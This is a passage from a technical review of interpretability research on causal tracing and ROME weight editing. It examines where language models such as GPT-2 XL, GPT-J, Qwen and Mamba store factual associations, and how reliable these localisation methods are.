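| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In traces that corrupt the subject with noise and measure effects in logits, the middle subject tokens have a larger total effect than the last one. This makes the importance of the last subject token, one of the better-supported parts of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, look considerably less secure. But the totals include the first few layers, so they don't show that the middle-layer peak itself moves to another token. In GPT-J, too, the last subject token's advantage was larger in probability than in logits.

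Fierro and colleagues had the same problem with EuroLLM. Attention at the last subject token appeared to matter more than the MLP layers at the end of the prompt when they measured effects in probabilities, but not when they used logits. They based their main conclusions on logits, which show no early MLP site in XGLM.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit does not rise. After replacement the model strongly favours "Kyoto", so a patch that damages the computation will tend to lower the logit of "Kyoto" and look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda, who nonetheless trust the logit difference most, advise checking the two answers separately. Lu and colleagues did so, and found that 0.394 of their 0.463 logits came from the right answer rising. Restoring the expert still never made the right answer the model's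 top prediction.

Neither measure is much use if the model doesn't know the facts. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) tested an experimental architecture that knew the answer to only 65 of the 21,919 CounterFact prompts. The study therefore compared the model's whole output before and after each patch using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This method doesn't require choosing an answer, but it can show a large effect that has nothing to do with the fact.

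### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a single MLP layer has little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten together. Another method is to restore the layers one at a time and add up the effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods using noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiment. Joint restoration gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. Its peak was usually at least 20% higher with other corruptions and measures too. The middle layers had only a weak peak, at layer 15, when restored one at a time.

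Suppose the window covers layers 14 to 16. If only layer 14's MLP output is restored, the MLPs in layers 15 and 16 still respond to a mostly damaged vector and may add misleading content. Restoring all three outputs overwrites that content. The three layers may also perform a computation together that none of them can do alone.

When effects are measured in probability, restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, even if the layers don't interact. In the two-answer example, suppose d starts at −6 and each of three layers adds 2. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 1.5 percentage points, so the three separate gains total under 5 points. Restoring all three together brings d to 0 and the probability to 50%. This particular excess disappears when the effects are measured in logits.

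Adding up the effects of single layers doesn't give their joint effect either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the joint effect of corrupting several components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group. Ten layers have 1,013 interaction terms, and these can be negative. In the name task on GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 attention heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Without the circuit, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well recovers some of the lost difference.

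Restoring a window of layers therefore measures their combined effect and doesn't isolate the effect of any single layer. Lu and colleagues found the same difficulty inside one layer. Restoring a whole mixture-of-experts layer helped in both of their models. In Qwen3, the expert they selected accounted for 51.4% of the average gain. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, and only the pair the router chose stood out.

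Window size also matters when comparing models. A ten-layer window restores 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but 36% of GPT-J's 28, so GPT-J's peak may look taller and broader even if both models recall facts in the same way. Hase and colleagues used ten layers for their Space Needle example in GPT-J and five for their main analysis. Fierro and colleagues set the window at 12% of the layers, which gave four layers in XGLM, five in EuroLLM and three in mT5.

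*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers some support for relative windows. It argues that most layers of a language model make similar small updates and average out each other's errors. In the small artificial networks it trained, the average update per layer was inversely proportional to the number of layers. If large models behave the same way, a deeper model needs a wider window to restore the same share of the computation. The study also traced the Space Needle prompt in Pythia-12B and compared the result with published traces of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Across these models, the early and late groups of layers seemed to take up roughly constant fractions of the network. Five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability for a trace. The evidence is therefore thin, since it rests on one new trace and a comparison with published figures.

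### Restoring tests sufficiency, corrupting tests necessity

The factual experiments of Meng and colleagues and of Zhang and Nanda both put clean activations into a corrupted run, so they test whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, not whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show how far apart the results of the two tests can be:

| Circuit | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
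|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B is enough | Answer returns | No effect |

They also describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where an MLP neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron's output does, because the neuron received both words in the clean run. A restoration experiment would therefore find only the neuron, although corrupting either the head or the neuron stops the model from predicting "Prize".

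At the last subject token in a factual prompt, attention could be just as necessary as the MLP layers and still look much less important in the trace. Attention may have to assemble "Space", "Need" and "le" before an MLP layer can respond to the name. In that case, restoring the MLP output skips the assembly, while restoring only part of the attention output does not.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues put this into a formula. For a component M, let the score be, for example, the logit difference:

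restoring effect = score(corrupted run, M clean) − score(corrupted run)

corrupting effect = score(clean run) − score(clean run, M corrupted)

The corrupting effect equals the restoring effect plus an interaction that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. This interaction has a proven upper bound that grows with the distance between clean and corrupted activations. In GPT-2 small, the two effects rank attention heads very similarly when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names (a rank correlation of 0.919). When the prompt uses unrelated names instead, the correlation drops to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. One head that copies names has the largest restoring effect in GPT-2 small, at 2.575 logits, but ranks only twelfth by corrupting effect, at 0.294.

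These experiments did not involve facts or MLP layers. But noise strong enough to obscure a subject's name is a large change, so there is little reason to expect the two tests to agree in causal tracing. A necessity test can also miss a component that matters, because other components may take over when it fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other components made up for about 70% of what was lost.

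Meng and colleagues' severing test starts from a corrupted run, so it shows only that the MLP layers are necessary for the restoration, not whether they are necessary when the model processes an undamaged prompt. Severing and plain restoration can also give different results on factual prompts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but severing the same layers made little difference.

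## Editing facts as a test of where they are stored

After tracing activations, Meng and colleagues edited weights with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test where GPT-2 XL stores facts. If a middle MLP layer stores the Space Needle's location, changing that layer's weights should make the model place the Space Needle in another city, however the prompt is worded, and leave its answers about other landmarks unchanged.

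### How ROME changes a fact

ROME changes only the output matrix W of one MLP layer. In Meng and colleagues' version of the key-value picture, the key k is the list of all the layer's neuron responses, and the value is Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they need a key for the Space Needle, a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

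The key comes from the last subject token, "le", because tracing had identified that position. The researchers have the model generate 50 short random texts, put each one before the subject's name, and record the neurons' responses at "le" in the chosen layer. They average these responses to get the key, k\*, so that it depends less on the text before the name.

The value comes from a search that leaves all weights fixed. The researchers use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at "le". For a candidate vector z, they minimise

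L(z) = −log p_z(Paris | prompt) + D

Here p_z is the model's prediction with z in place, and the first term is an average over the random opening texts. D is the KL divergence between the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" with and without z. It penalises vectors that would make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower. The best vector is the value, v\*. The relation and the new object affect only this value, and the key represents only the subject.

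The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes the keys that the layer normally receives. It is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text (any constant factor in C cancels out). The vector v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new output and the old one, and Λ is that gap divided by a single number. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the number and gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

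(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so a different subject receives a share of the change that depends on how closely its key resembles k\*. Suppose, for simplicity, that C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0). The key (0.2, 1) then receives a fifth of the change and the key (0, 1) receives none. In a real layer, C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which many ordinary keys are large. Among all changes that map k\* to v\*, this one disturbs the layer's existing pairs of keys and values least, measured by squared error. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

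### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first used zsRE, a standard set of factual questions. Each of their 10,000 records contained a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8% of cases. It also did well on paraphrases, though two other editing methods trained on zsRE did better. Accuracy on the unrelated facts stayed at 24.2% after the edits, but the other methods barely changed it too. An edit is most likely to change facts about similar subjects, and zsRE mostly tests distant ones.

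CounterFact is a harder test. Each record contains a false object to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one. The records also include rewordings and prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is correct and should stay. The table shows how often the edited GPT-2 XL gave the wanted object the higher probability in 7,500 test records. The wanted object is the new one in the first two columns and the old one in the last.

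| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed many neighbours, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on rewordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. However, the scores only compare two objects, so they don't show that ROME's edits were weaker on rewordings. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 points on rewordings.

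Some edits also affected free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

To connect editing with tracing, Meng and colleagues repeated the benchmark with edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token. There, generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, and generalisation was best at layer 18. They took this agreement with the trace as confirmation that these MLP layers store the associations.

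Part of this pattern would probably appear wherever the facts were stored. At "Space", the model has not yet processed the full name, so a key from that token could match other names that start the same way. At "of", keys from many prompts asking for a city may be similar, so an edit there would tend to change the model's answers about other landmarks too. The last subject token is a good place to single out a subject. The sweep also compares averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that a fact is easier to edit in the layer where its own trace is strongest.

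### Tracing does not predict which layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. They took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, many of which peaked outside the usual editing range of ROME and its successor MEMIT (layers 4 to 9), and edited each one separately at nine different layers. For each edit they computed a rewrite score, the share of the possible gain that the false object achieved:

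rewrite score = (p(false object after edit) − p(false object before)) / (1 − p(false object before))

They compared this score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

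In regressions on rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. ROME can hardly work there, because no later attention layer can carry the new content from the subject to the end of the prompt. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the gap between layer 28 and the other layers. The scores at those other layers are also so close to the maximum that they leave little variation for tracing to explain.

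The result doesn't depend on this ceiling, though. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing also failed to predict edit success on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, and when they measured the trace only at the last subject token. It added only 0.2 points for the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where the choice of layer should matter most.

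They also replaced causal tracing with a necessity test, setting the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in an otherwise intact run and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. The size of the drop didn't predict edit success either, so the mismatch isn't due only to restoring activations in a noisy run.

Hase and colleagues' findings are compatible with the sweep by Meng and colleagues, because middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if the causal trace for a particular fact doesn't predict how well editing it there will work.

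### Why Fact Forcing is different

Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other goals, illustrated here with the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain:

| Goal | Prompt | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original test) | intact | raises the probability of a false answer, such as "Sweden" |
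| Tracing Reversal | intact | raises the probability of the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | intact | lowers the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | intact | raises the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | noisy subject | raises the probability of "Spain" |

They ran every version with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link with tracing, mainly when they edited by fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned five adjacent layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, the gain was only 0.3 points.

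Fact Forcing resembles causal tracing more closely than the other versions do, because it starts from the same noisy subject and aims to bring back the same correct answer. Hase and colleagues could rule out the choice of answer as the reason for its stronger link with tracing, because Fact Amplification also aims for "Spain" and shows a weaker link. They could also rule out the direction of the change, since raising and lowering the probability of "Spain" gave similar results. The remaining difference is the noise. A plausible explanation is that a noisy prompt no longer contains enough information about the university, so the edited layers have to supply what is missing. Restoring clean outputs also supplies it, so the two methods may tend to work in the same layers. Even for Fact Forcing, though, tracing added only about three points.

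The failure of Fact Erasure is more surprising, but these edits do not delete a stored entry, so they may not need to find one. ROME lowers the probability of "Spain" the same way it raises the probability of "Sweden", by making one layer produce a different vector for the subject. Such an erasure can succeed while the original association stays intact elsewhere.

### Later tests of where to edit

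More recent results largely support Hase and colleagues, although they do not make tracing useless. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B with a variant of ROME. They edited each fact at its own best layer, found by trying every layer, and compared this with editing all facts at one fixed layer. The fixed layer did nearly as well. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, rewrite accuracy was 98.7% with the fixed layer, 100% with individual layers and 94.2% with a layer chosen by causal tracing. The differences were larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where accuracy was 82.6% with the fixed layer, 89.0% with individual layers and 68.9% with the traced layer.

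The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models. Datta and colleagues also found that layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, so tracing gives some information about the model as a whole, but little about individual facts. The unstable traces that Benz and colleagues found for reworded prompts are also less of a practical problem, because a good fixed layer works for most facts. But this doesn't show where the facts are stored, because a fixed layer would work well whether it held all the facts or was just a convenient place to override them.

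*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the sweep over tokens and layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked positions and can use words on both sides of a gap. Editing again worked best at the last subject token and in the lower to middle layers. The best layers only partly overlapped with those found by causal tracing, so the researchers chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

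That study also found that edit success depends on more than location, so a failed edit does not prove that the researchers chose the wrong layer. Edits with one-token answers worked about equally well in diffusion models and in matched ordinary models. With longer answers, such as "Inter Miami", success fell much more sharply in the diffusion models, even though the edits were in the same kind of place. This happened because diffusion models fill in such answers step by step, while the edit had been optimised only for a completely masked answer. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

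Tracing remains a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to pick a block of adjacent layers in each of six models. In Qwen3, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 after instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests). Given the results above, this shift alone is not enough to conclude that the facts or the best layer for editing moved.

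### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

The ROME formula suggests why so many layers can be edited. The edited matrix is W + abᵀ, where a is Λ and b is C⁻¹k\*. If x is the list of neuron responses, the edit adds (bᵀx)a to the layer's output. The vector b detects the Space Needle, and a pushes the prediction towards "Paris". For this to work, the neurons must respond differently to the Space Needle than to other subjects, and later layers must be able to use what the edit adds. Neither condition requires W to have contributed to the prediction "Seattle" before the edit.

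Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) worked out this explanation in detail in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as its output has entries, so W must map at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Activity in those dimensions may well distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, but it cannot affect the answer. Activity along other directions, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could affect the answer but hardly differs between the two landmarks on ordinary prompts.

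Let u be a disconnected direction and d a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we patch activity from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt only along (u + d)/√2, the landmarks' difference along u also changes the activity along d. That change reaches the output and can turn "Paris" into "Rome", even though d did not distinguish the landmarks before the patch.

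In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found single directions that changed answers in this way, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that W maps to zero. Patching the layer's entire neuron activity also barely changed the answer. This patching result is weaker evidence than it seems, because restoring a single MLP layer does little even in the original causal traces.

Makelov and colleagues then approximated ROME edits by a similar change along one direction. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation closely matched the ROME edits, and its rewrite scores fell below 0.001 when they removed the part that W maps to zero. They conclude that ROME probably works in many MLP layers whether or not those layers recall the fact. The close match begins just above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues got their best results. It therefore supports this explanation most directly in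 layers that ROME does not usually target, though edits in those layers still work.

In Wang and Veitch's experiment on attention heads, random heads often matched the chosen ones when the researchers searched for the best possible edit, but the chosen heads did clearly better with a simpler steering method. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. A peak in a sweep can therefore arise because the editing method suits some places better than others. ROME might have a similar bias, though nobody has shown this for facts in MLP layers.

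Successfully editing a fact at a layer is therefore not enough to show that the fact is stored there. The edit shows that the layer can override the model's answer, and that it can distinguish the subject well enough for the new answer to apply to few other subjects. To support the claim that the fact is stored there, researchers would need evidence that the edit changed the weights that had supplied the old answer.

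Even though this argument fails, that does not refute the tracing result. Hase and colleagues think causal tracing reveals where representations carry factual information, which is a different question from where best to edit the model. They also credit it with identifying the last subject token as a good place to edit, and ROME does work better there on average.

### Does an edit insert knowledge?

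Even a well-placed edit may insert something much narrower than a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* whether edits carry over to statements that should change with them. In their symmetry test on countries and capitals, they used ROME to change Canada's capital in GPT-2 XL from Ottawa to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Rome as the capital of Italy.

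The synonym test used people's fields of work. If an edit moves the philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also rate "linguist" above "philosopher" when asked what he was. In both tests, ROME changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in Llama 2 7B. Success on the reversed and synonymous statements was much lower. In a separate example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

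Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They point out that ROME can edit grammar too. It made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", while sentences about pilots kept the correct verb. This weakens the case for a special store of facts, because the same method works on something that isn't a fact.

The symmetry failures are less damaging than they first appear. ROME attaches the new answer to the key for "Canada", so there is no reason to expect the edit to change the answer when the prompt starts with "Rome". Meng and colleagues say that edits are directional and that changing both directions takes two edits. "Tooth pain" also produces a different key from "toothache". The occupation test is more serious because the subject stays the same and only the wording of the answer changes. But the Pierre Curie edit did carry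 over from "medicine" to "physician", so ROME doesn't always fail at this.

These tests also measure what the edit inserted, which may differ from what the model learned in training. A model could have learned a fact in both directions and through several components, while ROME changes only one route to the answer. In the Canada example, the old fact evidently remained, since the edited model called Ottawa "the capital of Canada's federalist system of government" when the prompt began with the city's name.

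## English facts traced in other model families

Comparing a multilingual model's Turkish traces with GPT-2 XL's English ones mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the model. Let A(model, language) be some measure taken from a trace, such as attention's share of the effect at the last subject token. With Qwen2.5 as the other model, the difference splits into two parts:

A(Qwen, Turkish) − A(GPT-2 XL, English) = [A(Qwen, Turkish) − A(Qwen, English)] + [A(Qwen, English) − A(GPT-2 XL, English)]

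Comparing Turkish with English prompts in Qwen measures the effect of the prompt's language, while comparing Qwen with GPT-2 XL on English prompts measures the effect of the model. If Qwen already recalls English facts differently from GPT-2 XL, an unusual trace in Turkish may have nothing to do with Turkish. The same problem applies to multilingual models such as XGLM, so researchers need English traces from other models before they can attribute a difference to language.

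### Restoration in 17 models

Choe and colleagues made the widest comparison of this kind, testing 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they took 100 English CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly and ran three tests at the last subject token: restoration, severing and a knockout of whole layers.

Restoring the early MLP layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, which matches the familiar pattern. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, restoring the early attention layers had large effects.

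The contrast is less clear across all 17 models. In the Qwen family as a whole, MLP and attention layers both contribute at the early site, according to the paper's appendix. GPT-2 Large, an English-centric model, also has a sizeable early attention effect, although the smaller GPT-2 models do not.

The DeepSeek result is not independent of the Qwen result. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its own larger model, R1. The early attention effect appears in the distilled Qwen models but not in the distilled Llama model, which suggests that it comes from the original Qwen models and not from DeepSeek's additional training.

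### Severing gives a different answer

Choe and colleagues next used the Gini coefficient to find the layers that contributed most. This number is 0 if every layer has the same effect and approaches 1 if a single layer accounts for nearly all of it. In the two Qwen-based models, most of the attention effect came from the fourth layer. The researchers then severed the layers with the most concentrated effects and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

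| Model | Early layers that stand out in restoration | Drop after severing attention | Drop after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models. Severing attention had its largest effect in GPT-2 XL and none in the DeepSeek model, the reverse of what the restoration results suggest.

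Choe and colleagues conclude that severing does not suppress attention properly. They argue that information can take another route when one attention route is blocked, whereas an MLP layer works on each token separately and has no alternative route.

They are probably right to distrust severing here, but there is a simpler reason. In a restored run, attention at "le" still draws on noisy vectors from the rest of the name, so much of its output is already corrupted and freezing it at the corrupted value changes little. The MLP layers at "le" take only the clean vector as input, so freezing them removes a great deal. Severing could therefore show a small effect for attention even in a model that needs attention to recognise the Space Needle.

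The large drops for MLP layers are more informative. In both Qwen-based models, a restored state loses about 84% of its effect when the selected MLP layers cannot respond to it. The MLP layers therefore seem essential to later processing, whatever role attention plays.

### Knocking out five layers

For the third test, Choe and colleagues left the prompt intact and zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five adjacent layers. They then collected the model's 50 top-ranked output tokens for the subject and compared them with words from Wikipedia passages about it. A token counted if a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, gave it a similarity of at least 0.7 to one of those words. The score is the percentage of the 50 tokens that counted.

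Knocking out early MLP layers substantially lowered the score in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention layers also lowered it substantially. Choe and colleagues take this to confirm that Qwen stores many of its factual associations in early attention layers. They consider the knockout more reliable than severing.

The knockout tests attention more fairly, because the other subject tokens are clean and attention can carry useful information from them. But it tests only whether a layer is necessary, and early attention may be necessary just because it combines the name's tokens for the MLP layers.

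The score is also only a loose measure of whether a model recalls a particular fact. A model that can no longer recall "Seattle" could still score well by listing "tower" and "observation". The similarity threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since "art" and "painting" pass with a similarity of 0.72 while "movie" and "cinema" fail with 0.68. Five layers make up 31% of Llama 3.2 1B but only 10% of GPT-2 XL, so the same knockout does very different amounts of damage.

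The knockout results also don't divide neatly by model family. In Llama 3.2 3B, blocking early attention clearly lowered the score, although restoring attention at that token had shown no clear effect. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B depended on both attention and MLP layers, and the results for its distilled Qwen 7B were inconsistent.

### What early attention may be doing in Qwen

Other researchers have found the early attention effect in Qwen too, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5 7B. MLP layers in the middle of the network had strong effects at the last subject token. Attention had its strongest effects in roughly layers 1 to 5, at both the middle and last subject tokens.

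Researchers disagree about whether MLP or attention layers matter more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes traces of the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. In both models, the early site was mainly due to MLP layers, with early attention making only a secondary contribution in Qwen. Dream, a diffusion model built from Qwen2.5's weights, had the same secondary contribution. As with DeepSeek's distilled models, the effect seems to carry over with the Qwen weights, even when the later training is quite different.

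A trace of the diffusion model LLaDA 8B illustrates how attention can stand out without storing anything. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the researchers restored parts of the network separately and together:

| What the researchers restored in LLaDA 8B | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
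| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, but the eight MLP layers together recovered more than three times as much as attention in layer 0, which would look like the key component in a layer-by-layer comparison. The researchers suggest that the MLP layers retrieve the fact using what attention has written at the subject's tokens. The same mechanism could explain why Qwen's attention effect comes mostly from one layer, though no one has tested Qwen by restoring its MLP layers together.

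If attention only joined the tokens of a name, its effect should largely disappear for one-token subjects. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts rewritten to use such subjects. The two small Qwen-based models still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, so joining tokens can't be the whole explanation. But a token's attention output includes a transformed copy of that token's own vector. Restoring that output puts clean information about the subject back into the network below most of the MLP layers, which can then retrieve the fact as usual. Restoring early attention while severing the MLP layers above it would show whether attention can supply the answer without them.

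*Where Identity Lives* (2026) provides some evidence about weights as well, from a study of what models that handle both images and text know about particular people. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, transplanting the MLP weights alone recovered most of the effect of transplanting MLP and attention weights together, and the gain came mainly from the lower and middle layers. Tracing this model and Qwen3-VL 8B on text questions also showed the MLP effect at the person's name and the attention effect at the last token. This weakens the claim that Qwen keeps its facts mostly in attention, although knowledge of particular people may not be typical.

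Early attention effects aren't unique to Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports them alongside early MLP effects, at the tokens of the entity's name, in every language model it tested. The safest reading is that Qwen has an unusually visible early attention effect in addition to the MLP site, and that how much it differs from other models depends on the test.

### Design or training languages?

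Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but they did not identify a feature that could cause it. They compared the width of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, and the tokenizer and its vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B have MLP layers of similar width (8,192 and 8,960 neurons) and large vocabularies (about 128,000 and 152,000 tokens). Both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation. Llama's results nevertheless resemble those of GPT-2 XL, which has a much smaller vocabulary and an older type of attention.

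The comparison does not account for the languages in the training text. Alibaba says Qwen2.5 supports more than 29 languages, including Chinese, whereas GPT-2 XL is English-centric and Llama is somewhere in between. A model that learns many languages might rely more on early attention to identify the language and entity a token belongs to. This is speculation, but it fits the data about as well as an explanation based on architecture does.

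Comparing DeepSeek's distilled models can't separate the two explanations, because the Qwen and Llama models they started from differ in both design and training text. A clean test would train one architecture twice, once on English alone and once on many languages, and trace the same English facts in both versions. Without that test, the Qwen result shows that the model matters, but not whether multilingual training is part of the reason. It also can't show whether the prompt's language matters, because every prompt was in English.

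The depth of the early site also varies between models. *Moir* restored single hidden states in three model families, using English CounterFact prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B both have 32 layers, but the effect at the last subject token peaked at layer 4 in Llama and at layer 11 or 12 in OLMo, depending on the version. Since the prompts were in English for both models, a similar gap between a Turkish trace of one model and an English trace of another could come from the models rather than the languages.

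The heights of these peaks are less trustworthy. After instruction tuning, Qwen3 8B peaked at 1.11, so restoring one state appeared to recover more than the noise had removed. *Moir* averages each fact's indirect effect divided by its total effect, including facts for which noise lowered the probability by little more than one percentage point. A few of those facts can dominate an average over 41 usable prompts. These traces also restored whole hidden states, so they can't separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention.

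### GPT-J and Llama 2 with a corrupted relation

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, but added noise to the relation instead of the subject, so it tests something different from traces that corrupt the subject. Nearly all of the effect appeared at the last token of the relation. Averaged over layers, the effect at that token was 2.23% in GPT-2 XL and 3.15% in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06% at any other position. In Llama 2 the effect was much weaker, at 0.06%, but it was still largest at that token.

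This is consistent with the early site, because the experiment could hardly have detected it. In the Space Needle prompt, the relation comes after the subject, so noise on the relation cannot reach "le". The state there is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring it changes nothing. Only prompts that put part of the relation before the subject can show any effect there.

The study's findings about the end of the prompt are more useful. At the last relation token in GPT-2 XL, words associated with the relation accumulated up to about layer 36 of 48, and blocking MLP layers reduced them more than blocking attention did. So MLP layers also contribute at the late site, where Meng and colleagues had emphasised attention.

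An editing example from the same study fits the idea that the early site retrieves facts about a subject before the model uses the relation. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also placed him at the football club Shanghai Shenhua. The researchers proposed editing at the last relation token instead, which left his club as Barcelona.

### Mamba, a model without attention or MLP layers

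A harder test of generality is a model that has neither component. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced Mamba-2.8b, a state-space model. Such models carry information forward in a running state that they update at every token, without looking back at earlier tokens individually. Each layer adds one output to the hidden state:

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

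Here, s brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does. The gate g depends only on the current token's vector, as an MLP layer's output does, and ⊗ multiplies s and g entry by entry. The matrix W_o maps the product to the layer's output.

The researchers corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé, and averaged the results over 400 facts. Restoring hidden states revealed the same two regions as in GPT models, an early site in the lower and middle layers at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. Up to layer 46, only the states at the last subject token mattered, and then the effect shifted abruptly to the last prompt token.

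No component of Mamba played the specialised role that MLP layers play in GPT models. The s outputs had strong effects only at the late site, as attention does in GPT models. The gates' effects were somewhat stronger at the early site, but very weak, and the full outputs o mattered at both sites. Severing any of the three reduced the effect of early states. ROME also worked on several of Mamba's matrices across a range of layers, and best on W_o, but successful edits don't show where facts are stored.

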